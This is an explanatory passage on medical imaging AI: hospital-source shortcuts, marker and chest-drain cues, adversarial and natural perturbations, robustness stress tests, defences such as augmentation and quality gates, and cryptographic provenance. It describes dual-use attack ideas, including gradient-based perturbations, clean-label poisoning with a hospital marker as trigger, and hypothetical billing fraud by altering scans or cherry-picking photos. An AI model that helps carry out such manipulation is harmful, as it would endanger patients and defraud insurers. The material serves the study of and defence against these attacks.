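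A real model would probably combine the marker with the appearance of the lungs. The odds of disease are 4 to 1 at hospital A and 1 to 9 at hospital B, so an X-ray whose lungs look equally typical of disease and health should score 0.8 if it comes from A and 0.1 if it comes from B. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, an X-ray from B triggers the alarm only if the lungs look at least nine times as typical of disease as of health. Statistically, this is the best use of the information as long as both hospitals keep seeing the same mix of patients. The scores become unreliable if B opens a pneumonia ward or a third hospital with a different mix buys the product.

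### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, looked for this problem in 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was labeled on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. The team trained a classifier on the Mount Sinai and NIH images together and kept the Indiana images for an external test.

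The model's AUC was 0.931 on new patients from the two training systems and 0.815 on patients in Indiana. But it scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH patients alone. The combined score can exceed both because many of the pairs used to calculate it match a sick patient from Mount Sinai with a healthy one from the NIH, and recognising the hospital is enough to rank those pairs correctly. Ranking patients by hospital, without using the X-rays, gave an AUC of 0.861.

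The pooled model scored 0.815 in Indiana, if anything better than the models trained on NIH or Mount Sinai images alone, which scored 0.725 and 0.756. The drop from its internal test score therefore doesn't show that pooling harmed its performance in Indiana. Pooling distorted the internal test, which made the model look much better than it was.

The team trained another classifier to name the source of an image, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Metal markers helped, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify it as coming from the NIH, although each region's score also reflects some of its surroundings. Cropping out the marker would therefore not have solved the problem.

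The most convincing evidence came from an experiment in which Zech and colleagues varied only the pneumonia rate at each hospital. They assembled five groups of 10,000 Mount Sinai and 10,000 NIH patients, kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%, and trained a model on each group.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same two systems | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
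| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more the two rates differed, the better the model did on images from its own hospitals. Its scores on the Indiana images fell, but those scores are uncertain because only 39 of the images showed pneumonia.

Labelling may explain some of the original gap in pneumonia rates between 34.2% and 1.2%. Mount Sinai's X-rays came mostly from patients too ill to leave the ward, but its labelling software also counted pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility. A model that recognises Mount Sinai's X-rays may therefore be learning how they were labelled.

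A single hospital can also contain several sources. At Mount Sinai, a classifier made no errors on 6,254 test images when distinguishing portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored one department's images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so a model could also have used these differences to predict it.

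### COVID-19 models and their markers

In the two-hospital example, each hospital has some sick and some healthy patients. But DeGrave, Janizek and Lee studied data in which all the sick patients came from one source and all the healthy ones from another (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021).

The first dataset combined 408 COVID-19 X-rays from scientific figures and websites with 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 from the NIH, a common approach at the time. The second looked safer because its 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images came from the same region of Spain, but the negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, over different periods.

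Models trained on the first dataset did very well on new images from it, but lost half their performance on the second. If performance means the AUC above chance, that is like the AUC falling from 1 to 0.75. Models trained on the Spanish images also did well on new images from their own dataset and poorly on the other. The gap remained when the team tried simpler networks, and when they counted Spanish patients as positive only if their radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

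The researchers then tried to identify the shortcuts. Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a model's answer, often pointed to side markers, image edges and arrows added for publication. Next, the researchers trained a generative network to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones. It made the lungs cloudier, as a radiologist would expect, but it also changed the markers and borders.

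Finally, they swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image. The model's log odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose by 13.85, enough to move a score from 0.001 to 0.999. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. This is stronger evidence than a saliency map because the researchers changed the suspected cue and measured the effect on the model's output, though this result comes from one pair of images.

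DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the models' performance came from signs of COVID-19. The exact share is hard to establish because some shortcuts, such as the patient's position, worked in both datasets. Even the performance that held up on the external test may have come partly from shortcuts.

### Machines with signatures

Later studies found that other kinds of medical images also have recognisable sources. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, studied photoacoustic imaging, in which laser pulses make tissue emit ultrasound. Their images came from two machines of the same model and showed 295 people, some healthy and some with narrowed leg arteries.

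A classifier trained to identify which machine produced an image reached an AUC of 1.0, even after corrections for broken sensors, noise and skin depth. It still reached 0.98 on patches of 3 by 3 millimetres, so the machine's signature was spread through the image.

The team then trained models to detect the disease and varied the correlation between machine and disease by choosing which patients to include. With no correlation, the models performed about equally on both machines. With a complete correlation, they classified everyone on one machine as sick and everyone on the other as healthy. Some bias was already visible at a correlation of 0.25. If each machine has the same number of patients and half of all patients are sick, that correlation means 62.5% of patients on one machine are sick, compared with 37.5% on the other. The correlation in the two-hospital example is 0.70.

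In this study, the disease was hard to detect (AUC of about 0.77) but the machine was easy to recognise. Models may rely less on the machine when the disease is more obvious. The two machines were also different versions of the product, so Bender and colleagues can't say how much of the signature is specific to an individual machine.

Adding training data from other sources can make a model less accurate. In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) started with a Canadian screening dataset, on which their model had an AUC of 0.737. When they added abnormal cases from two public collections to the training set and tested on the same Canadian patients, the AUC fell to between 0.620 and 0.644.

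All the healthy examples were Canadian, so any image that looked foreign was certain to be abnormal. That cue was useless in the test, where every image was Canadian. A classifier could tell the three datasets apart almost perfectly, so it is plausible that the model relied on this cue. But the added cancers also differed from those found in screening, and one collection consisted of scanned film, so the experiment doesn't separate these possible causes.

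### Do large pretrained models still encode the source?

They do, at least in pathology, where models analyse microscope images of tissue. Laboratories stain tissue differently, and each scanner adds its own colours. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten models that turn an image into a list of numbers. For each image they found the 50 others with the most similar numbers and computed, over the whole dataset,

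*R* = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same medical centre.

Only one model, Virchow2, had an *R* above 1, at 1.2. A simple classifier using the numerical output of another model, Phikon-v2, identified the centre 99.3% of the time and the cancer type 83% of the time. Information about the centre also affected diagnoses. When Phikon-v2's nearest neighbours led to a wrong cancer type, the closest misleading image came from the patient's own centre in over 95% of cases, compared with 20% by chance.

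Newer models still have this problem. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites an evaluation of 20 pathology models in which none was fully robust, although those trained on more data tended to do better. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) also found no model that was robust on all samples.

The evidence on X-ray models is thinner. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that a classifier could tell four large public datasets apart almost perfectly, but the classifier was trained to do so. *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026) tested whether pretrained models encode which dataset folder an image is stored in, and cautions that this doesn't establish that they encode the hospital.

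A model can also encode the source without using it. In the photoacoustic experiment, when machine and disease were uncorrelated, the network's early layers carried information about the machine, but its final answers showed no notable bias. The risk returns when a developer adapts the pretrained model to a new dataset in which source and disease are correlated.

### A shortcut that belongs to the treatment

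Some shortcuts exist in every hospital. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, which is much easier to see on an X-ray than the collapse. A model that learns to look for drains will find patients who have already had treatment, and may miss those who have just arrived in the emergency department.

Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite an earlier model with an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on those without. They found a much smaller gap, 0.840 against 0.812, in MedCLIP, one of the pretrained models from the backdoor experiments. The smaller gap may be real progress, but the drain labels were unreliable. Software had assigned the labels for patients without a collapsed lung, and it had missed drains in three of the five images the team inspected.

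### Shortcuts and backdoors

A shortcut and a backdoor can look alike from outside, since in both cases an irrelevant pattern changes the answer.

| | Shortcut | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Ordinary differences in patients, machines or treatment | Someone poisons the training data |
| Intent | None needed | An attacker chooses the pattern and the answer |
| Does the cue occur in ordinary use? | Yes, often on every image from a source | Usually only when someone adds it |
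| Does external validation expose it? | Often, unless the new hospital has the same cue | Rarely, because the test images lack the trigger |

The distinction is harder to apply when an attacker exploits a cue that nobody planted. Suppose a model associates hospital A's marker with disease, and someone pastes that marker onto a healthy patient's X-ray to justify an expensive treatment. This has the same effect as activating a backdoor, but it is evasion because nobody poisoned the training data. The example is hypothetical, but DeGrave and colleagues performed technically the same operation when they swapped markers.

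Such an attacker needs no access to the training data and could find usable cues by studying public collections. Inserting a real chest drain to fool the software would be impractical, but someone could edit one into or out of the image file. In either case, investigating the people who supplied the training images would not identify a culprit.

A contributor could deliberately send only images of sick patients, all genuine, correctly labelled and carrying its marker, so that the model learns to treat the marker as a sign of disease. This is clean-label poisoning, with the marker as the backdoor's trigger. If a hospital sent identical files because its research project covered only sick patients, it would have created a shortcut instead. Rebalancing the data would weaken the link between marker and disease in either case.

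### What the usual remedies leave unsolved

Balancing the sources means giving each the same share of sick patients, so that the source no longer predicts the label. This worked in both the pneumonia and the photoacoustic experiments, but it can mean discarding a lot of data. In the two-hospital example, making half the patients at each hospital sick would leave only 600 of the 2,000 images. Making 10% sick at both would leave about 1,222 images, but only 122 of the 900 sick patients.

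A developer also has to know which sources to balance. Equal disease rates at two hospitals don't help if each hospital scans its sicker patients on a different machine from the rest, and many re-uploaded datasets no longer record the machine. Balancing is impossible when all the sick patients come from one source. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek therefore advised that every institution should contribute both positive and negative cases, but said their suggestions would not be enough to overcome shortcut learning.

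Harmonising makes images from different sources look more alike, for example by matching their brightness or stain colours. But classifiers still recognised the source after the mammograms were processed identically and after the elaborate corrections to the photoacoustic images. In pathology, *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports that correcting both the stain and the model's internal numbers did not eliminate the loss of performance between centres. A developer can also train a model to ignore the source, but if source and disease coincide completely, this removes the signs of disease too.

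Testing a model on hospitals left out of its training shows how well it works elsewhere, though it doesn't repair the model. A developer can train on all hospitals except one, test on that one, and repeat this for each hospital. The held-out hospital needs enough sick patients for a precise result. With 39 pneumonia images in Indiana, the 95% confidence interval for the pooled model ran from 0.745 to 0.885.

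Developers should also report the AUC for each hospital separately, because pooling several held-out hospitals can inflate the score, as combining the Mount Sinai and NIH patients did. Even separate results don't reveal a shortcut that all the hospitals share, such as a chest drain. To find out whether a model recognises a collapsed lung or the drain used to treat it, a developer needs X-rays taken before the drain was inserted.

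## Evasion and small natural disturbances in the image

Evasion means changing an input to a trained model so that it gives a wrong answer, for example by pasting one hospital's marker onto another hospital's X-ray. Other forms of evasion don't depend on the model having learned a shortcut such as the marker, and may change the image so little that a person sees no difference. Images also change without anyone meaning harm, when patients move, X-ray doses vary or software compresses files, and a model can get these images wrong too.

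### Does evasion need an attacker?

On a strict view, evasion requires intent. The words "so that" in its definition imply a purpose, and a patient who coughs during a scan isn't trying to mislead a model. *Securing the Diagnosis of Medical Imaging* (Al Nasim, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) also describes evasion as something adversaries do: they can't alter the classifier, so they craft inputs that it gets wrong. On a broader view, intent shouldn't matter, since a missed tumour harms the patient equally whether an attacker or a cough caused the error.

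The broader view is right about the harm, but attacks and accidents need different tests. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, give a separate measure for each. In slightly simplified notation, these are

corruption robustness = average over *c* of P(*f*(*c*(*x*)) = *y*)

adversarial robustness = minimum over ‖*δ*‖ < *b* of P(*f*(*x* + *δ*) = *y*),

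where *f* is the model, *x* an image and *y* its correct label. The disturbance *c* could be blur or noise, and each kind counts as often as it occurs in practice. The change *δ* is added to the pixels, and *b* limits its size. Corruption robustness is therefore the model's average accuracy on disturbed images, while adversarial robustness is its accuracy under the worst change within the limit. Researchers usually look for the worst *δ* for each image separately.

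A model's accuracy under random image changes can be much higher than its accuracy under attack, even when the set of possible changes is the same. Suppose a hospital's X-rays come out at any of 50 exposure settings, all equally common, and for each patient the model gives a wrong answer at exactly one of them. Its average accuracy is 98%. An attacker who knows which setting fails for each patient, and can choose it, reduces the accuracy to 0% using only images the hospital could have produced by accident.

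Choosing an image for the error it causes is still evasion, and the attacker may not have to edit a file. A clinic that earns more from suspicious moles could photograph each mole 20 times under different lighting and submit only the picture that its software scores as most dangerous. If each photograph of a harmless mole had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Photographs of the same mole resemble each other, so the real chance would probably be lower.

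Tian, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Bias Field Poses a Threat to DNN-based X-Ray Recognition*, tested an attack that imitates a bias field, a common fault in X-rays in which uneven radiation makes the brightness change gradually across the image. The attack multiplies each pixel by a factor that varies smoothly over the image and is tuned to make a classifier fail. On pneumonia images from Kaggle, it fooled the ResNet50 network 38.69% of the time. Most attacks that could add any pattern of noise succeeded every time, so limiting the attack to natural-looking changes made it much less effective.

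The smooth changes worked better than the noise attacks on models that the attacker had not used to compute them. Smoothly altered images made to fool ResNet50 also fooled DenseNet121 14.05% of the time, compared with 0.18% for the best noise attack. Tian and colleagues suggest that realistic changes expose weaknesses that different networks share. However, they added the uneven brightness in software, so it is unclear whether anyone could produce the same patterns with an X-ray machine.

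### Perturbations computed from the model

During training, software calculates the gradient, which is how the penalty would change if each weight moved slightly. The same calculation works for pixels, so an attacker who has the model's weights can find which direction to shift each pixel to raise the penalty. A small change computed this way to cause an error in a particular model is called an adversarial perturbation.

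Tiny shifts can have a large effect because an image has so many pixels. Take a simplified model that multiplies each of 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels by a weight of 0.005 or −0.005 and adds them up to get the log odds of disease. If the attacker may shift each pixel by 4/255 of the brightness range, about 1.6%, and every shift pushes the same way, the log odds change by

50,176 × 0.005 × 4/255 = 3.9.

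An attack that lowers the log odds by 3.9 reduces a score of 0.90 to 0.15. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out across the image's 50,176 pixels. They typically change the log odds by 3.9/√50,176, or about 0.02, which leaves the score at 0.90. Real networks are more complicated, but this is roughly why a model can cope with visible noise and still fail after a much fainter change computed by an attacker.

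In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) ran adversarial attacks on three medical classifiers.

| Classifier | Accuracy, original images | Pixels shifted by up to 2/255 | Pixels shifted by up to 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma on skin images | 87.5% | 10.8% | 0.0% |
| Diabetic eye disease on retinal photographs | 89.0% | 19.0% | 0.0% |
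| 14 findings on chest X-rays | 86.5% | 64.1% | 45.5% |

Wrong answers could also get very high scores. On one X-ray of a patient with fluid around the lungs, the score for that condition fell from 95.02% to 0.02%, and the score for a hernia rose to 92.33%.

It is less certain that a radiologist would miss these perturbations. Xu and colleagues describe some of theirs as invisible to the human eye, and Tian and colleagues measured image quality with BRISQUE, an automatic score. Neither the description nor the score can replace asking radiologists, who often enlarge an image or change its contrast as they read it. The three radiologists in the CT-GAN experiment did not notice that tumours had been added or erased, but CT-GAN rebuilt the tissue convincingly instead of laying a faint pattern over the whole scan.

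Samuel Finlayson and colleagues brought the problem to doctors' attention in 2018 and 2019. Xu and colleagues cite their argument that adversarial images could manipulate any clinical system that uses machine learning for diagnosis or payment, even with a person involved. Billing fraud is the most obvious motive. Al Nasim and colleagues describe upcoding, in which a provider bills for a more expensive service than it delivered, and note that insurers increasingly use machine learning to check claims. A provider could alter a scan so that the insurer's software produces the same inflated diagnosis as the claim. Their $250 billion figure covers all medical fraud, however, and upcoding does not require altered images.

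A clinic trying to defraud an insurer would also have easier access than an outsider, because it already controls the images it submits. An outsider would have to change the file somewhere between the scanner and the model. However, the clinic would probably not have the weights of the insurer's model. It could compute the perturbation on a substitute model, but in Tian and colleagues' tests, noise computed for one network fooled another at most 2.53% of the time.

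An attacker without the model's weights can also send it many slightly different images and learn from its answers. *Cracks in Embeddings* (Mansur, Yadav and Mishra, 2026) tested two such attacks on four chest X-ray models. Three of the models lost at most 0.01 of AUC, while the fourth fell from 0.65 to 0.60 under one attack and 0.53 under the other. One attack was limited to 80 queries per image, and more queries might do more damage. More than doubling the brightness of the images lowered the AUC of the three sturdier models by 0.06 to 0.10, a larger drop than either attack caused.

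### What disturbs a medical image

Every imaging method has its own faults. *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) simulates 28 disturbances specific to particular kinds of medical image and 12 general ones, such as blur and JPEG compression. The table is based on that list, with skin photographs added.

| Type of image | Common causes | What appears in the image |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray | Exposure, scattered radiation, movement | Light or dark images, grey haze, blur |
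| CT | Low dose, metal, movement | Grain, streaks, shading |
| MRI | Movement, uneven fields in the scanner | Faint repeated outlines, gradual brightness changes |
| Ultrasound | Bone or gas that blocks sound, repeated echoes | Shadows, false lines |
| Tissue slide | Differences in staining | Colour shifts |
| Endoscopy | Light on wet tissue, bubbles | Bright spots, hidden tissue |
| Retinal OCT (a scan of the retina's layers) | Blinking, poor focus | Missing strips, blur |
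| Skin photograph | Lighting, camera distance | Colour and brightness shifts, blur |

Noise in X-ray and CT images depends largely on the dose. X-rays arrive as separate photons, and the number that reaches a given spot on the detector varies by chance. If the expected number is *N*, the relative variation is about 1/√*N*, which is 1% for 10,000 photons and 10% for 100. Halving the dose makes the relative noise about 1.4 times as large. A hospital that lowers its doses to protect patients will therefore give noisier images to a model trained on higher-dose ones.

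CT has an additional problem because the scanner calculates each image from measurements at many angles. Where a ray passes through metal or both shoulders, so few photons get through that streaks spread across the image, an effect called photon starvation. *Location-Aware Fine-Grained Representation Learning for Medical Vision Foundation Models* (2026) simulates this by reducing the number of photons for the 30% of rays that the body weakens most. It simulates movement by displacing the measurements by 5 millimetres. The measurements no longer agree with each other, which causes streaks and shading in the image, whereas movement would only blur an ordinary photograph.

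Some disturbances arise after the scan. A CT scan distinguishes more densities than a screen can show, so software selects a range, called a window, and converts it to shades of grey. With the settings in the same paper, the lung window runs from −1,350 to 150 Hounsfield units (the CT density scale) and the bone window from −1,300 to 2,700. Two tissues 50 units apart differ by 3.3% of the grey scale in the lung window but only 1.25% in the bone window. A model built for one window but given the other therefore receives very different pixels, even though the scan itself is intact.

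These faults affect some patients more than others. Small children and people in pain find it hard to keep still, and larger patients absorb more X-rays, which leaves fewer photons for the detector and makes the image noisier. A model that is sensitive to movement or noise will make more mistakes on these patients' images.

### Stress tests and flipped answers

In a stress test, researchers alter test images in known ways and measure how the model's answers change. Xu and colleagues applied 14 types of disturbance, including noise, blur, rotation and changes in brightness, to the images for their three classifiers. For each image, they made a sequence of versions, each only slightly different from the one before. They then measured the flip probability, the share of pairs of neighbouring versions for which the model gives different answers. Hendrycks and Dietterich had introduced this measure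 for ordinary photographs.

The flip rates were 9.52% for the melanoma classifier, 12.36% for the diabetic eye disease classifier and 38.09% for the chest X-ray model. It's hard to tell how bad the last figure is. It appears as the overall rate in the paper's table, but as the rate for changes of scale alone in the text. The chest model assigns 14 labels, and a change in any one seems to count as a flip. If each label flipped independently 3.4% of the time, at least one would flip 38% of the time. The 14 disturbances also include snow and spatter, which come from tests on ordinary photographs and don't occur in a scanner.

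On the skin images, the more accurate networks were less stable. VGG19, an older design, had an accuracy of 83.38% and changed its answers only about 3% as often as the melanoma classifier, which had an accuracy of 87.5%. A developer choosing between the two on accuracy alone would pick the less stable one.

A model's accuracy can stay the same while many of its answers change. Suppose a model classifies 1,000 patients as diseased or healthy and is right about 900 of them. After a small change in exposure, it gets 50 of those 900 wrong but corrects 50 of its earlier mistakes. Its accuracy is still 90%, although 100 patients have received a different answer. Average accuracy can also obscure the effect of a rare disturbance, just as it can obscure errors in a small group of patients. If 3% of scans are blurred and the model's accuracy is 60% on those and 90% on the rest, its overall accuracy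 is still 89.1%.

Islam, Li and Glocker (2023) found in *Robustness Stress Testing in Medical Image Classification* that the AUC can conceal a different kind of change. They trained four networks on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, and tested them on 38,240 other CheXpert images and part of a second collection, MIMIC-CXR. They altered the images' brightness, contrast, sharpness, blur and gamma (which mainly affects the middle greys), each at six severities.

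For the two networks with detailed results, the AUC for detecting fluid around the lungs was between 0.86 and 0.90 in every patient group on unaltered images, and it barely changed in most of the stress tests. But at a fixed alarm threshold, the share of sick patients the models caught and the share of healthy patients they wrongly flagged often rose or fell together.

This happens when a disturbance changes all the scores but not their order. For example, a darker exposure might multiply every score by 0.6 in the set of nine X-rays used earlier to explain the AUC.

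| | Normal exposure | Darker exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, pneumonia | 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.54, 0.48, 0.36, 0.18 |
| Scores, healthy | 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.42, 0.24, 0.12, 0.06, 0.06 |
| AUC | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Sensitivity at a threshold of 0.5 | 75% | 25% |
| False alarms | 1 | 0 |

The AUC stays at 0.85, but the model misses three of four sick patients instead of one. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 for the dark images would restore the original result. Using 0.3 for all images would cause an extra false alarm among those of normal brightness without finding another sick patient. The hospital therefore has to know which images are dark, but a validation study that reports only the AUC would not show that it needs to check.

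Islam and colleagues found that vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate, were more robust than the older convolutional networks. But the one they retrained lost much of its advantage when it started from random weights instead of weights learned from ordinary photographs. The advantage may therefore come more from training on photographs than from the transformer design.

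They also trained and tested models on 52,710 skin images from five sites, keeping 40% for testing. Performance varied significantly between sites, and a transformer was again steadier. The convolutional network had an AUC of 0.70 for patients over 59 and 0.80 for middle-aged patients, while the transformer scored 0.82 and 0.84. Sites can differ in their patients as well as in their cameras and lighting, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of image differences.

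### Are newer models steadier?

Small natural disturbances in an image can mislead some models on some tasks. Cui and colleagues tested five models that combine images and text, using 500 samples for each task. They set the severity of each disturbance with a standard measure of image similarity, so that a given level of blur altered the image about as much as the same level of noise.

Gemini-2.5-flash, a general-purpose model from Google, correctly answered 67.0% of questions about clean medical images, the highest accuracy of the five models tested, but lost 36.1 points on disturbed images. MedGemma, a medical model, lost only 3.1 points. A small drop doesn't by itself show that a model is safer. MedGemma started from a lower accuracy, so it had fewer points to lose, and a model that ignored the image and guessed from the wording of the question would lose none. Google and OpenAI have since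 replaced the general-purpose models in this test, so the results may not apply to their current products.

MedGemma was far less steady at drawing a box around part of an image, placing 65.4% of boxes correctly on clean images and 22.3% on disturbed ones. For this task, the researchers had adapted it with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Caption scores hardly changed, but the measure, BLEU, counts the words and phrases shared with a reference text, so a caption that says "left lung" instead of "right lung" can still score well.

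LoRA also did poorly when Cui and colleagues used it to adapt models that outline organs and tumours. They scored each outline by its overlap with the correct one, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match. Disturbances reduced the score by 0.048 on average after LoRA, compared with 0.025 after retraining all the weights. Nine of the 15 worst disturbances were specific to medical imaging, so a test designed for ordinary photographs would miss them.

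Imam, Marew and Yaqub (2025) seem to contradict this in *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, where they recommend LoRA for making models more robust. They used it to adapt BioMedCLIP, one of the models from the backdoor experiments, with a small number of clean images. But they compared the result with models that had received no such training, while Cui and colleagues compared LoRA with full retraining. Both findings could easily be true if LoRA improves robustness, but by less than full retraining does.

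The adapted model was still fragile. Imam and colleagues report errors relative to those of CLIP, an image-and-text model from OpenAI. From these figures, the adapted model's accuracy on blood cells works out to about 80% on clean images and about 19% with impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values. BioMedCLIP without the extra training classified only 8.6% of the clean cell images correctly, so its small losses under noise are weak evidence of robustness. On one of the two chest X-ray sets, the adapted model made 70% fewer errors than CLIP on clean images but 13% more on images with ordinary random noise.

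Other recent tests give no simple ranking of disturbances. *MedProbCLIP* (2026) tested models that match X-rays to written reports and found that noise was the most destructive disturbance, with even mild noise reducing performance substantially. *Structured Spectral Graph Representation Learning for Multi-label Abnormality Analysis from 3D CT* (2025) describes a CT classifier whose performance was stable under weak noise and declined only mildly as the noise grew. In *Perceive and Calibrate* (2025), simulated movement lowered one score on MRI questions from 91.8 to 84.4 but barely changed one on X-ray questions, which went from 72.1 to 72.9.

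*Cracks in Embeddings* (November 2026) tested four models, one trained on ordinary photographs and three on medical images. The model trained on photographs lost 0.11 of AUC under very strong noise but only 0.02 when the images were much too bright. The three medical models were hardly affected by the noise but lost more from the brightness. All four had an AUC of only 0.58 to 0.65 on clean images, so none could lose much before reaching chance level (0.5).

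Severity levels are hard to compare across such studies. Mansur and colleagues remark that their models' internal representations often changed most at the mildest brightness setting. But "mildest" is misleading, because the first setting on their list multiplies every pixel by 0.3, which makes the image very dark. These benchmarks also generally give each disturbance and severity equal weight, whereas Hendrycks and Dietterich's definition weights them by how often they occur. To apply that weighting, a hospital would have to count its own blurred and badly exposed scans.

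### Remedies and what they cost

Even if a developer confirms the source of every training image, checks that no file has changed and has experts review every label, the model may still fail when a patient moves during a scan or an attacker alters a new image. Good records still help the developer decide what to test. If they show that nearly all the training images came from one scanner at one dose, for example, the developer knows to test the model on other scanners and doses.

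The usual remedy is augmentation, or training on altered copies of the images as well as the originals. When Islam and colleagues added copies with different gamma, contrast and brightness, their convolutional network in particular became steadier under those same changes. Its AUC on skin images of middle-aged patients rose from 0.80 to 0.82, so there was no general loss of accuracy. But the added copies made some X-ray models less steady for women. Augmentation also covers only the changes the developer anticipates. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite work on ordinary photographs in which training on one type of blur was not enough to protect a model against others.

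Mansur and colleagues trained a small network on top of each of their four models, using both clean and disturbed images. For the model trained on ordinary photographs, the average AUC on disturbed images rose from 0.58 to 0.68. Part of this gain probably came from better training in general, because 0.68 is also higher than the original version's score of 0.65 on clean images. In another experiment, a simple classifier on top of the same model reached 0.75 on clean images without training on disturbed ones. One of the medical models scored 0.53 on overly bright images both before and after the new training, even though that training included them.

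Adversarial training uses computed perturbations in the same way, so that the model repeatedly trains on images designed to fool it. It is expensive, because the software has to compute new perturbations throughout training. Xu and colleagues tested three versions, and the best results were

| Classifier | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, after adversarial training | Original images, no defence |
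|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 0.0% | 82.8% | 87.5% |
| Diabetic eye disease | 0.0% | 34.0% | 89.0% |
| Chest X-ray findings | 45.0% | 83.9% | 86.5% |

One of these versions also cut the flip probability under natural disturbances to 0.0% for the first two classifiers and 0.3% for the third. However, a model that called every mole benign would never flip, and if 80% of the moles were benign, it would be right 80% of the time, with or without an attack. Sensitivity on clean images would show whether the steadier model can still recognise melanoma.

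Xu and colleagues acknowledge that perturbations that are too small leave the model easy to fool, while those that are too large reduce its accuracy. Al Nasim and colleagues warn that adding many adversarial images can seriously reduce accuracy in medical imaging. The gains may also not last. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that new attacks have often quickly defeated new defences.

A hospital can also leave the model unchanged and add an image-quality gate, which is software that measures blur, noise or exposure and rejects poor images before the model analyses them. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scans are badly disturbed, and a model misclassifies 8% of good scans and 40% of disturbed ones, making 96 errors in total. A gate that stops 80% of the disturbed scans, and by mistake 2% of the good ones, reduces the errors to about 78. Staff then have to repeat the 59 rejected scans or read them themselves,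 although 19 of them were good. Repeating an X-ray or CT scan also exposes the patient to more radiation.

The quality gate has to suit the model, because an image that is too bright for one model may not affect another. The gate would probably miss a perturbation computed to fool the model, since a shift of 1.6% in each pixel barely changes the exposure and sharpness.

Abstention means the model gives no answer when it is unsure and leaves the case to a radiologist. In the example with the dark X-rays, the hospital could send every patient with a score from 0.3 to 0.7 to a radiologist. The radiologist would then read four of the nine images, including those of three of the four sick patients, two of whom the fixed threshold had missed. The fourth sick patient, with a score of 0.18, would still count as healthy. Abstention works badly against an attacker, who can push the score well past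 the uncertain range, as the X-ray with the false hernia showed.

A model could also analyse several slightly altered copies of each scan and abstain if its answers disagree. This would catch some scans whose result depends on a small change in exposure, but it multiplies the computing time and could still miss an error that all the copies share. Patients still need a diagnosis when a gate rejects their scan or the model abstains. If a patient is too breathless to lie still for a second scan, a radiologist will need to interpret the first as well as possible.

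## What a provenance record can and cannot prove

Provenance is the record of where data came from, who handled it and what they did to it. For a chest X-ray, a full record would include the hospital, the scanner, the date, and everyone who has since exported, cropped, converted or relabelled the image. Even a perfect record doesn't correct a blurred image or a false label.

Official definitions of data integrity sometimes include provenance. The US National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with CISA (the American cybersecurity agency), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, quotes one that covers both provenance and compliance with an organisation's own rules. For data in transit, it adds the narrower meaning that nobody has changed the data unexpectedly. Cryptography can test integrity only in this narrower sense.

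### Hashes, signatures and manifests

SHA-256, a common cryptographic hash, turns a file of any size into a string of 256 bits. There are about 10⁷⁷ such strings, so two different files will practically never share one by chance. But anyone can calculate a hash, so an attacker who replaces an X-ray can also replace the hash stored beside it, and the two will match. The recipient therefore has to get the hash by a route the attacker doesn't control, or check a signature on it.

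A hospital signs a file with a private key, a secret number that only the hospital holds. Software calculates the file's hash and combines it with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but nobody can produce a valid signature for a different file without the private key. An organisation that has checked the hospital's identity issues a certificate linking the public key to the hospital's name.

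A valid signature therefore shows that someone with access to the hospital's key signed exactly these bytes, but not that this person looked at the image or was honest. A research coordinator who prepares exports could poison some of the images and have the hospital's software sign them in the usual way.

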